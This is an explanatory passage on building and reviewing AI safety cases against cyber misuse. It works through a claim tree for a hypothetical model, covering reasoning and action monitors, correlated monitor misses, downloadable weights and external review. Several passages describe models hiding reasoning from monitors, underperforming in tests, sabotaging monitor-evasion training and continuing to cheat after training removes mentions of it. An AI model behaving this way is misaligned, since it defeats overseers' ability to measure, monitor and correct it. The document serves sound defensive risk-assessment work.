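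They then work backwards from an acceptable level of harm. Starting from an estimated $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage, they calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion. To keep the addition below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to

1 ÷ 67.9 ≈ 1.5%

of its level under public access. The safeguards in the worked example leave 13 of 60 extra successes, or about 21%. To reach 1.5%, they would have to add about 1.2 days per request instead of half a day.

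The 1.5% target is only an illustration. Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure values themselves, and the $500 billion figure has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $1 billion benchmark comes from a California law about single incidents, while their estimate adds up many small crimes over a year. They also don't account for AI's help to defenders.

Using the benchmark to judge a particular model raises another problem. The same calculation attributes about $50 billion in extra harm to a model that never completes the simulated corporate attack. Nearly all of that harm comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes. A model could therefore exceed the limit fiftyfold without having any of the advanced abilities that set Mythos Preview apart.

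Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, which link the probabilities of events so that analysts can update the whole calculation when new evidence arrives. If a red team finds a universal jailbreak, for instance, the developer could raise the estimated chance of success for every attack that the same safeguard is meant to block. A network would account for the dependence between attempts better than a formula that treats them separately. But larger networks need many more probabilities, and experts find it difficult to give well-calibrated ones.

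### The dispute over quantitative thresholds

Goemans and colleagues would object to the final step in all of these methods. They left the objective of their own template unquantified because, in their view, linking test results to a numerical limit would suggest a rigour "not within reach". They admitted that a qualitative threshold leaves considerable room for interpretation, but considered it the most honest choice for now.

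The newer models give some support to this view. Anterola and colleagues estimated the chance of taking over a corporate network at 60% using results from the simulated network, but at 8.4% when they multiplied the probabilities of the separate steps. They report this sevenfold gap as an unresolved problem.

Expert judgement does not settle such questions either. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about a ransomware scenario and found wide disagreement about quantities such as the number of attackers. Language models role-playing as experts gave much lower estimates of total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The estimates of AI's effect in the other eight scenarios came from language models alone. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

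Experts do not yet seem close to agreeing on a better method. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what counts as the state of the art. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI nevertheless calls for developers to use state-of-the-art methods, without defining them. Nuclear engineers have estimated accident probabilities since the 1970s, but they can specify in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues argue that this is not possible for general-purpose AI.

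Supporters of quantitative models reply that vague thresholds hide the same uncertainty. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets experts identify exactly where they disagree. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy model, but maintain that an uncertain model is generally better than none. Some companies have already put numbers in their thresholds. Jackson and colleagues list one from the AI company Magic, which applies if a model makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to discover new zero-days, and an outsider could try to measure that reduction.

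The worked example suggests that both sides are partly right. If attackers' average patience were 60 days instead of 20, successes with safeguards would rise from 14 to 51 a year. With a limit of 20 successes, M would pass or fail depending on a number that nobody has measured, so Goemans and colleagues have good reason to distrust the verdict. But the calculation shows where better evidence would help most. An error of 20% in the measured delay would only move the estimate to between 10 and 18. A developer wanting a more reliable figure should therefore study how long real attackers persist before paying for more red-teaming.

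## Joining the three arguments into one case

Each of the three arguments covers only part of what the hypothetical model M might do for an attacker, so a developer has to join them to make a claim about a whole attack. It has few examples to follow, since Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that existing AI safety cases tend to treat isolated problems, such as misuse safeguards or model updates, with no overall scheme for fitting claims, arguments and evidence together.

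### A claim tree for one pathway

In this pathway, an amateur tells M to steal files from a small company's patched network and leaves it to work as an agent. An attempt ends when M gets the files, the attacker gives up or the developer stops it. The top claim limits M's success rate instead of its uplift. This is stricter, because uplift cannot exceed the success rate. All the figures are illustrative.

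- Claim 1: For six months after release, an amateur who uses M as an agent through the monitored public service has at most a 5% chance per attempt of stealing files from a small company's patched network.
  - Claim 1.1 (coverage): Every successful attempt takes one of three routes. M gets through the bottleneck steps without written reasoning, with reasoning the monitor cannot read, or with reasoning the monitor can read.
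    - Evidence: an outside expert's breakdown of the attack into steps, and a sample of successful test runs that two reviewers sorted separately.
  - Claim 1.2 (incapability): At most 0.5% of attempts succeed without written reasoning.
    - Evidence: test runs in which M has its tools and the best plan an amateur could supply, but writes no reasoning or notes. Testers repeat the runs with filler tokens and after fine-tuning.
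  - Claim 1.3 (illegibility): At most 1% of attempts succeed with reasoning the monitor cannot read.
    - Evidence: legibility scores for full transcripts, success rates at each score, and runs in which a red team tries to change how M writes.
  - Claim 1.4 (monitoring): At most 1.5% of attempts succeed with readable reasoning before the developer stops them.
    - Claim 1.4.1: With readable reasoning and nobody intervening, M completes at most 30% of attempts.
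      - Evidence: runs on practice networks with the safeguards off.
    - Claim 1.4.2: The developer fails to stop at most 5% of those successful attempts in time.
      - Evidence: red-team attacks on the monitor, with the time of each alarm and each response.
  - Claim 1.5 (deployment): The service that the public uses is the one the testers tested.
    - Evidence: a security audit of the weights, and logs showing that the model, its reasoning settings and its monitor match the tested versions.

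Clymer and colleagues want the developer to justify claims like 1.5 before arguing about the model's behaviour, because every later measurement depends on those claims.

### Whether the three routes cover everything

An attack has many steps, and M might do one without written reasoning and then write pages of reasoning about the next. Tests that restrict M to one route at a time would miss an attack that M can complete only by mixing routes. The developer therefore needs a rule for sorting mixed attempts, and a workable one is to sort each attempt by its most visible bottleneck step. If M wrote readable reasoning about at least one bottleneck step, the attempt falls under claim 1.4, because the monitor had reasoning it could flag. If M wrote only unreadable reasoning about those steps, the attempt falls under claim 1.3. If M wrote nothing about any of them, the attempt falls under claim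 1.2.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, attach a "sideclaim" to any argument that divides a problem into parts, stating that the parts are disjoint and complete. In their example, the argument for a system with two hazards needs three parts, one for each hazard and one for both occurring together. A safety case that leaves out mixed attempts has the same kind of gap as an argument that leaves out the third part.

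The sorting rule affects what the tests must include. For claim 1.3, testers have to let M do some steps without writing anything. For claim 1.4, the red team has to include attacks in which only one bottleneck step leaves readable reasoning, because these give the monitor the least to read. An attacker might also take a difficult step to another model and bring back the result, so some runs should start with that step already finished. A successful run that reviewers cannot place under any of the three claims counts against claim 1.1.

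### When failure chances add

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes two ways of supporting a claim. In a complementary argument, each part covers a different portion of the claim, so all the parts must hold. In an alternative argument, each part supports the whole claim, so some support remains if one part fails. Claims 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 are complementary because an attacker needs only one of the three routes to work, so the chances of success on each route must be added together.

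| Route | Success rate if nobody intervenes | Share of successes not stopped | Unstopped successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| With unreadable reasoning | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| With readable reasoning | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Any route | | | at most 3% |

The monitor in this example reads only M's reasoning, so it stops nothing on the first two routes. The 3% is an upper limit whether or not the failures are related. The developer should use this sum because an agent that fails one way can try another. If the attacker had to commit to one route in each attempt, the chance of success could not exceed 1.5%, the largest of the three figures.

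Multiplying the three failure rates would give a very different answer:

0.5% × 1% × 5% = 0.00025%

That is one in 400,000, whereas 3% is about one in 33, so multiplying understates the limit by a factor of 12,000. Each route leads to the files by itself, and multiplying would only suit an attack that had to get past three independent obstacles in a row.

Bloomfield and Rushby show how much confidence in a main claim depends on the rule used to combine its supporting claims. They take three supporting claims in which an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence. If all three must be true and nothing is known about how they are related, confidence in the main claim could be as low as 55%. If each one independently supports the whole main claim, confidence is 99.7%.

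Adding the three rates also shows where improvement would help. Suppose further tests raise the success rate with unreadable reasoning from 1% to 6%. The total becomes 0.5% + 6% + 1.5% = 8%, and M no longer meets the 5% limit. A better reasoning monitor would not be enough, because even one that missed nothing would leave 6.5%. The developer would have to make M's reasoning more readable or find another way to cover that route.

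### Steps that depend on each other

The 1.5% for the readable route is 30% × 5%, the chance that M completes the attack multiplied by the chance that the developer fails to stop it. This is correct only if the developer fails to stop 5% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts, 300 would succeed if not stopped, and the developer fails to stop 50. If those 50 are spread evenly across all attempts, 15 of them are among the 300, which gives the 1.5%. But the attempts most likely to succeed may also be the hardest to notice. In the worst case, all 50 succeed, and this route alone contributes 5%.

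Bloomfield and Rushby treat a chain of detection and response in the same way, using an example from Barrett and colleagues. The claim is that a dangerous AI function will be out of service within a week. For this to happen, the developer must detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and take the system offline within another day. The assessors had 48%, 81% and 56% confidence in these steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded. Multiplying these figures gives only about 22% confidence in the whole claim.

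### Repeated attempts

A 3% limit per attempt can still mean a large risk from a persistent attacker. If ten attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.03)¹⁰ ≈ 26%

At 8% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 57%. But the attempts may not be independent. If M fails because the network has no weakness it can use, trying again adds little. Ten attempts at 3% each cannot give more than a 30% chance of at least one success, however the attempts are related.

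Clymer and colleagues object to this formula for another reason, which is that the developer may react to a failed attempt. If each attempt has a chance s of succeeding and a chance c of getting caught, and the first catch ends the matter, the chance of success before a catch is

s ÷ (s + c)

They derived this for AI systems that attack on their own initiative, but it also applies to a user whom the developer can lock out. If the developer catches 57% of attempts, an attacker with a 3% chance of success per attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding before being locked out, however many attempts they are willing to make. The risk is much higher if the attacker can keep M on the two routes that the monitor cannot read. That attacker succeeds in 1.5% of attempts and is caught in only 3%, so they have a one in three chance of succeeding before being locked out. An attacker who escapes notice also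 learns from each failure. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the attacking side some practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

### Confidence in the total

The 3% is how often attacks succeed if the claims are true. A reviewer's doubts about whether the claims are true are separate, but they add up in the same way. The total depends on four measured limits (0.5%, 1%, 30% and 5%). If the developer has 95% confidence in each, the doubts add up to 20%, so it can be only 80% confident that all four hold. To be 95% confident in the total, it needs 98.75% confidence in each. For the 0.5% limit, that means 875 test runs without a success instead of 598.

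Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend adding doubts as a general method, because in a large tree it leaves almost no confidence in the top claim. For an argument divided into separate parts, they prefer an average that weights each part by its share of the risk. This suits hazards whose frequency engineers can estimate, but it is misleading for misuse because an attacker can choose the route. Suppose a reviewer has 95% confidence in claims 1.2 and 1.4 but only 60% in claim 1.3, and thinks that 5% of the risk lies on the unreadable route. The weighted average is about 93%, but if attackers can steer M onto that route, the 60% matters far more than the average suggests.

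### Second arguments for the same route

A developer can also support one claim in two ways, which engineers call a multi-legged argument. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used one to support a figure for how often the software in the station's main protection system would fail when needed. For claim 1.2, the first leg could be the tests of M without written reasoning. The second could be an argument, based on M's design, that the attack requires more consecutive steps of computation than M can perform between written tokens.

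If two arguments fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their separate chances, so assuming independence can make a weak pair look strong. In an extreme example from Dung and Mai (2025), *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they all failed in the same conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that developers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it is less reliable by itself.

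Legs can share a weakness because each rests on assumptions. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out how much this matters. In their example, each leg has a 10% chance of resting on a false assumption. Even when the assumption is true, there is a 10% chance (a) that the claim is wrong. If they cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is false, one leg gives 81% confidence. With two legs, the doubt is at most

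a(1 − r) + r

where r is the chance that both assumptions are false.

| Chance that both assumptions are false (r) | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10%: they are always false together | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1%: the figure independence would give | 89.1% |

The second leg helps only by protecting against a false assumption, so it adds nothing in the first row, where whatever undermines one leg also undermines the other. It cannot raise confidence above 90% in any row, because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assume that two sound legs are no better than one.

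*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies a more detailed model of safety software. One leg of the argument was a long series of tests without a failure, which assumes that the method for judging each test result is correct. The other was a mathematical proof that the software matches its specification, which assumes that the specification is correct. In a favourable example, each leg left 12% doubt and the two together left 4.5%, compared with the 1.4% that multiplying the doubts would have given.

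The second leg reduced doubt much less when the two assumptions tended to be wrong together. In one example, the chance that both were wrong was 10%, rather than the 4% it would be if they were independent. Testing alone left 7.4% doubt, and adding the proof reduced it only to 6.2%.

A second leg with favourable results can even lower confidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, just over 10,000 tests without a failure gave 99.96% confidence, and a successful proof then reduced it to 96.7%. Their model assumes that the proof always succeeds when the specification is wrong, so its success made a wrong specification more likely and the software therefore less trustworthy. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the numbers behind this result are unlikely to match what real experts believe, but the reasoning applies to tests of AI models. If M fails every task in a set, including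 easy ones that similar models solve, a reviewer should suspect that the test is faulty or that M is not trying. A second set with no successes would strengthen that suspicion.

For claim 1.2, the two legs proposed above are a fairly good pair. The tests depend on M having performed as well as it can, and the argument from design depends on a correct estimate of how much computation the attack requires. Either assumption can be false without the other being false. Two sets of tests that use the same prompts and fine-tuning method would be a poor pair, because if one failed to bring out M's ability, the other probably would too.

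### Measuring whether monitors fail together

One monitor can also catch what another misses, and the overlap between monitors is easier to measure than the overlap between assumptions. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran several checks on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, 560 of which the checks should have blocked. Some of the checks were language models acting as judges, and another was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text.

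| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Almost five times as many actions got past both judges as would have if their misses were independent. The fixed rules were less accurate than either judge, but pairing a judge with the rules worked better than pairing it with the other judge, because the rules missed different actions. Yang also found that improving one check does not always improve the combination. An extra package of rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20% but caught nothing that combinations of three judges had missed.

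Some of the overlap may arise because certain actions are hard for any check to recognise, so using judges from different companies might not remove it. The results also come from a fixed collection of actions, with no attacker adapting to the checks. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matches none of them. Even without such an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a part of the collection they were not designed for. A developer can use Yang's method to choose monitors, but should measure again how often they miss the same harmful actions, using a red team that can adapt.

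### Causes that weaken several claims at once

The 3% limit does not require claims 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 to fail independently, because their figures can be added whether or not they do. Shared causes still matter because they can make several of the figures wrong at once. Suppose a reviewer thinks each claim has a 10% chance of being false. If the doubts are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one claim is false and a 0.1% chance that all three are. If all the doubt comes from a single cause, both chances are 10%, so at least one false claim is less likely, but three false claims are a hundred times more likely.

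| Cause | Claims affected | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| A new design lets M compute more between written tokens | 1.2 and 1.3 | Repeat both sets of tests on the new design |
| M underperforms in tests | 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 | Fine-tune M on worked solutions and test it again |
| The legibility grader and the monitor are closely related models | 1.3 and 1.4 | Use people or an unrelated model for one of the two jobs |
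| Training rewards text that looks harmless | 1.3 and 1.4 | Compare M's reasoning before and after the training |

Schulz describes two experimental designs that would have the first effect. One is a looped network, like the design that press reports attributed to GPT-6 Astra. In the other, the network's final internal state goes back into its first layer without becoming a word. Either design could let M do more of an attack without text and leave less meaning in the text it does write. If the success rates rose from 0.5% to 4% without written reasoning and from 1% to 6% with unreadable reasoning, the total would rise from 3% to 11.5%. The monitor's measured miss rate might not change, so a developer that tracked only the monitor might not notice the increase.

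Underperformance has wider effects because nearly every figure in the tree comes from testing M. Suppose M's real success rates are 5% without written reasoning, 8% with unreadable reasoning and 60% with readable reasoning. If the monitor still misses 5%, the total is 16%. If M also held back when the red team tested whether it could evade the monitor, the real miss rate might be 20%, which would raise the total to 25%. Schulz warns that models may already be able to sabotage every stage of a test for hidden reasoning except the last, in which testers train the model to evade the monitor. A model could undermine even that stage by avoiding the behaviour the training would reward. As of October 2025, researchers had proposed remedies but not shown that they worked.

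Related models tend to share blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when similar AI models write, defend and test software, their failures correlate, and some defects become hard to see at any stage. In M's case, if the legibility grader missed a passage's hidden meaning, a monitor built from the same model would probably miss it too. People can share blind spots too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) recommends separating the red team from the people who build the safeguards, or bringing in outside testers.

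Training can connect the claims in less obvious ways. Schulz points out that when developers use a reasoning monitor to find and fix bad behaviour, the behaviour the monitor misses survives. He also cites work by Marks and colleagues on "feedback spillover", in which training a model's answers also changes its reasoning. For instance, penalising a model for mentioning cheating in its answers can remove mentions of cheating from its reasoning while the cheating continues. Penalising M's answers could therefore weaken the monitor much as penalising M's reasoning would.

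### What action monitoring adds

An agent that attacks a network has to act on it, whether or not it writes down its reasoning. Even if the commands run on the attacker's computer, M sends them through the developer's service, where a second monitor can read them. This monitor is the only means of detection on the first two routes and backs up the reasoning monitor on the third.

The case that failed had 6% success on the unreadable route and 8% in total. Suppose the developer adds an action monitor that fails to stop 20% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed on each route.

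| Route | Reasoning monitor only | Both monitors, independent misses | Both monitors, misses overlap fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| With unreadable reasoning | 6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| With readable reasoning | 1.5% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Total, at most | 8% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

The case now meets the 5% limit, although the action monitor's miss rate is four times the reasoning monitor's miss rate on readable text. Most of the benefit comes from the previously unmonitored route. Whether the two monitors fail independently matters only on the readable route, where it makes a difference of 1.2 percentage points.

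Output monitoring works similarly when M gives the attacker something to use elsewhere, such as working exploit code, provided it blocks the code before delivery. Neither kind of monitoring shows whether the network's owner agreed to the work. Written reasoning sometimes supplies that context, for example if M notes that the user asked it to hide its activity from the owner. Losing readable reasoning may therefore also make the action monitor less accurate, so testers should measure its 20% miss rate on attempts without readable reasoning.

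### Which argument should carry the weight

As long as M cannot complete the attack even with written reasoning and no safeguards, the safety case should rely mainly on general incapability, with monitoring as a backup in case M is more capable than it appeared in tests.

Once M can complete the attack by reasoning in text, the safety case depends mainly on the combined tree. The tree draws on both kinds of misuse safety case that Shah and colleagues describe, one based on inability and the other on red-teamed safeguards. As M improves, the monitor must catch a larger share of successful attacks. To keep undetected successes through the readable route at 1.5% of attempts, the monitor can miss 5% of successful attacks if M completes 30% of attempts, but only 2.5% if M completes 60%, and about 1.7% if it completes 90%. To support those miss rates with 95% confidence, the developer would need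 59, 119 and 179 independent test attacks respectively, with none missed.

If M can also complete the attack without written reasoning, a reasoning monitor is no longer enough to support the case. GPT-6 Astra has already carried out some attacks on a decoy system using only tool calls. Suppose M's successor succeeds in 20% of attempts without written reasoning, 6% with unreadable reasoning and 60% with readable reasoning. If the two monitors together miss 3% of successful attacks on the readable route, that route contributes 1.8% to the total rate of undetected successful attacks. To keep that total under 5%, the action monitor could miss no more than about 12% of successful attacks on the other two routes. Reasoning would still help reviewers understand an alarm, but the safety of the service would depend mainly on monitoring the model's actions.

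If monitoring is no longer good enough, a trustworthiness argument offers little help against misuse, so the developer has to limit who can use the model or what it can do for them. Vetting customers reduces the number of attackers with access, but the developer would need a new tree for those who remain.

### Downloadable weights

When anyone can download M's weights, claim 1.4.2 fails completely. M's reasoning and commands appear on the attacker's computer, where the developer can't read them or intervene. In the original example, the total rises from 3% to 0.5% + 1% + 30% = 31.5%. Shah and colleagues describe monitoring and access restrictions as ways to stop people from reaching dangerous capabilities through the developer's intended interfaces, but someone with the weights doesn't need those interfaces. A company that hosts a downloaded copy could monitor its own customers, but attackers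 could choose a host that doesn't.

Claims 1.2 and 1.3 may still be true, but they no longer provide any protection. They were meant to show that M has to do most of its dangerous work in text that a monitor can read, and nobody is reading it. That leaves only a general incapability argument, which Clymer and colleagues say must hold even if the model runs on unmonitored servers with a large amount of computing power. Attackers can also train their copy further, so the 30% may be too low.

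Stealing the weights has the same effect as publishing them, so the evidence for claim 1.5 includes a security audit of the weights. Shah and colleagues recommend limiting how many people can access the weights on their own, by having staff work through interfaces that the company can secure. They also propose using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by patching critical infrastructure quickly. For a downloadable model, faster patching could lower the success rate on all three routes, but only at companies that install the patches.

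## Reviewing the combined case and keeping it valid

The developer of M wrote the claim tree, chose the tests and will earn money if the conclusion is favourable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* treats this as motivated reasoning, the psychologists' term for thinking that serves a motive. The motive may be to find the right answer, but a developer writing a safety case for its own product may instead look for reasons to believe an answer it already has. Even honest authors who expect M to be harmless may pick proxy tasks that don't reveal its abilities, then take the low scores as confirmation.

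The paper's remedy is to have challengers look for flaws in the case as a prosecutor would, while developers argue for safety as a defence lawyer would. The people who wrote the case challenge it first, for example by assuming that it has failed and asking why. Colleagues who did not write it then look for flaws, followed by outsiders such as testing companies or government agencies. The writers revise the case after each round. In one review of a missile defence system, outsiders discovered that the system could launch by accident, which a participant credited to their different mindset.

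The courtroom comparison has a weakness, because a reviewer of an AI safety case usually can't compel evidence as a prosecutor can, and sees only what the developer chooses to show. The developer also decides whether to release the model, whereas in court a judge decides the case. The opposite biases of developer and reviewer are unlikely to cancel out when the developer has most of the information, so the reviewer's access limits how good the review can be.

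### A reviewer's procedure

The cheapest checks should come first, so that a reviewer can send back a weak case before paying for tests.

| Step | What the reviewer does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Completeness | Lists pathways and routes independently, then compares them with the developer's | The exact top claim, threat models, sales channels, incident records |
| 2. Inferences | Looks for defeaters to every step of the argument | The whole claim tree and unedited test reports |
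| 3. Test conditions | Compares the tested system with the one on sale | Configuration records and service logs |
| 4. Repeat tests | Reruns the most important tests on new tasks | M without safeguards, its raw reasoning, fine-tuning and computing time |
| 5. End-to-end test | Attacks a practice network through the real service | Ordinary accounts, legal permission and a contact who can halt the test |

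*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes a real attempt at much of the document-based part of this work. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with the company. Early on, they found problems that would have justified sending the case back immediately.

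**Completeness.** Reviewers should write their own list of pathways before reading the developer's, which would influence what they think of. Barrett and colleagues did this and found routes to harm that the published argument did not cover, including ordinary unreliability. They also had to define "severe harm" themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. For M, a reviewer might list a stolen customer account or an attacker who pays a criminal for one step. The reviewer would also sort a sample of successful runs into the three routes without seeing the developer's sorting.

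*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* distinguishes three types of defeater by what they attack. All three could apply to Claim 1.2 in the tree, that M succeeds without written reasoning in at most 0.5% of attempts.

| Type of defeater | What it challenges | Example for claim 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim itself | Another laboratory records 20 such successes in 1,000 runs |
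| Undermining | The quality of the evidence | The testers forgot to provide filler tokens |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The practice networks were harder to attack than most small companies |

Reviewers can find a defeater in past incidents without any access to the model. Google DeepMind had argued that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. Barrett and colleagues offered two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, and in 2012 a bad code deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither accident required stealth, only a privileged position and a failure of ordinary controls.

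The reviewers also wrote counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the system is not safe enough. In a counter-case for M, a reviewer might claim that amateurs can keep it working through tool calls alone, and then collect evidence for that claim. Writing a counter-case makes the reviewer state an objection precisely enough for the developer to answer.

Reviewers cannot investigate every doubt at once, so they should begin with defeaters that are likely to be true, quick to check and damaging to the top claim. For example, they might see a 30% chance that the monitor misses traffic from one cloud provider and a 20% chance that M is hiding an ability. If the first would take a day to investigate and the second a month, they should start with the first, even though the second could do more damage.

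**Test conditions.** Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind's case covered the model alone or with its tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees. For M, the reviewer should compare the version, reasoning settings, tools, token limits and monitor used in the tests with those in the service.

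Good test results can be weak evidence about deployment. The review found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed poorly on the stealth tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it was not stealthy enough to cause harm in deployment.

The reviewer should rerun the tests behind the figures that contribute most to M's total, using new tasks, because the developer's tasks may share a flaw. If the developer saw no successes without written reasoning and the reviewer saw six in 300 runs, there would be strong reason to doubt the 0.5% limit. At a true rate of 0.5%, six or more successes would occur less than once in 200 such tests. The reviewer also needs enough time with the model. AISI, for example, did not have time to finish testing GPT-6 Astra's monitorability as an agent.

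Separate tests can all pass while the combined system fails, for instance because alerts pile up at weekends. The reviewer therefore tests the system end to end by having M attack a practice company through the public service, with the monitor running and without telling the response staff when the attack will happen. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* lists as one defeater that a company may not follow its emergency protocol under pressure, and an announced drill would not answer that.

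A reviewer who sees no successes in 59 independent attempts could accept the 5% limit in M's top claim at 95% confidence. But if M's true rate is 3%, as the tree allows, there is only about a 17% chance of no successes in 59 attempts, so a sound case would usually fail. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the reviewer needs more than 600 attempts and has to allow up to about 20 successes. At $85 a run, AISI's estimate for an earlier model, 600 attempts would cost about $51,000.

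Some evidence has to stay confidential, but Barrett and colleagues recommend that the developer at least state that it exists, explain what it supports, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. They also argue that tests of a model whose workings nobody can inspect cannot justify a high-stakes release without evidence about the organisation itself. For M, the reviewer would ask who answers alerts at night and who has the authority to shut the service down.

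### Assurance 2.0 on a cyber case

Assurance 2.0, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, is a stricter method for challenging the inferences in a safety case. Those writing the case build a positive argument, challengers search for defeaters, and someone assesses and accepts any remaining doubts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the method to part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues.

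For the positive argument to be logically sound, the conclusion of each deductive step must follow from its premises, and the evidence for each claim must be strong enough to pass a threshold set in advance. For example, the three stages of the week-long shutdown described earlier fit into seven days only if nothing delays the move from one stage to the next. Stating that condition as a side-claim makes the deduction valid and gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge. Until a defeater is resolved, the claim it challenges and every claim above that one count as unsupported.

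The method also separates strong evidence from a conclusion that people already believed. One measure of the weight of evidence E for a claim C is

P(C | E) − P(C)

which is how much the evidence changes confidence in the claim. If a reviewer was 90% sure that M could not write a certain exploit and is 92% sure after a test, the test contributed two points. If another test raises confidence from 40% to 85%, it contributed 45 points, although the final figure is lower. A developer that began with a favourable conclusion may have a great deal of confidence and very little evidence.

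A checklist in the paper helps reviewers search for defeaters. It has four groups.

| Group | Question a reviewer could ask about M |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | Does "uplift" mean the same thing in the top claim and in the tests? |
| Uncertainty about the future | Could attackers have tools that nobody outside their group knows about? |
| Incompleteness | Does another safety case for M depend on an incompatible assumption? |
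| Cognitive bias | Did the authors choose a harder proxy task than they needed? |

Assurance 2.0 attaches probabilities only after these checks. The low confidence in the shutdown claim mentioned earlier came from multiplying illustrative figures for its components. Adding up the doubts about each component and subtracting the total from 100% instead gave a negative number, which was rounded to zero. For the claim to reach 95% by either method, each of its seven components would need about 99.3%. By the same arithmetic, a case with 70 such components would need about 99.93% for each.

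They doubt that anyone could justify such figures. Some components are predictions about people, such as whether executives would withdraw a profitable product within a day. The components also depend on one another, because the same team and budget may be behind all of them. A more thorough case can score worse, since each extra claim adds some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow manual corrections for this, but those require further judgement. Practitioners seem to share the scepticism. In 19 interviews cited in the paper, 13 people had negative views of quantitative confidence methods and one had a positive view.

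In an attempt to make the judgements repeatable, 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, took the place of human experts and played 40 kinds of specialist. Each copy gave estimates, saw a summary of the group's answers and revised its own over up to five rounds. On 100 public forecasting questions, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts used for comparison. It then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters to the cyber template was true. It put seven between 62% and 73%, including the claims that serious attacks may stay secret and that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. It put the eighth, that models scheme to resist fine-tuning, at 19%.

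If those eight estimates were right and independent, the chance that none of the defeaters held would be about one in 3,700. The authors expect further work on the template to deal with most of the defeaters. The panel's answers varied little between runs, but this shows only that the method is repeatable, because fifty copies of one model can make the same mistake.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers for comparison, to find the weakest part of a case or choose between two versions of it. Google DeepMind uses some of its harm estimates in a similarly limited way. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios as highly uncertain, but useful for deciding which scenarios deserve attention.

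### The objection from safety engineering

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, University of York) argues that AI developers have borrowed the name of the safety case and left out much of the method. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions from the first design onwards, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases mostly begin after training and rest on the claim that testers found nothing bad enough to prevent release. Those who write them often justify the method by its record in other industries, but the paper argues that this record is irrelevant if the techniques behind it do not carry over.

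They say the cyber template gives evidence for its claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. In the wider literature, they object to the suggestion that an organisation's culture matters mainly for weak models, since a dangerous model needs a careful organisation more. They also reject the proposal to review "risk cases" alongside safety cases, because Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and turned them down.

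They fear "paper safety", in which officials approve safety cases as a formality. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that developers may stop testing once they have one convincing argument. The York researchers answer both by pointing to established industries, where engineers collect evidence throughout development and keep revising the case until the system is retired. This answers the complaint about testing better than the one about reasoning, because a company that wants a particular conclusion can be just as selective about evidence when it collects it over a longer period.

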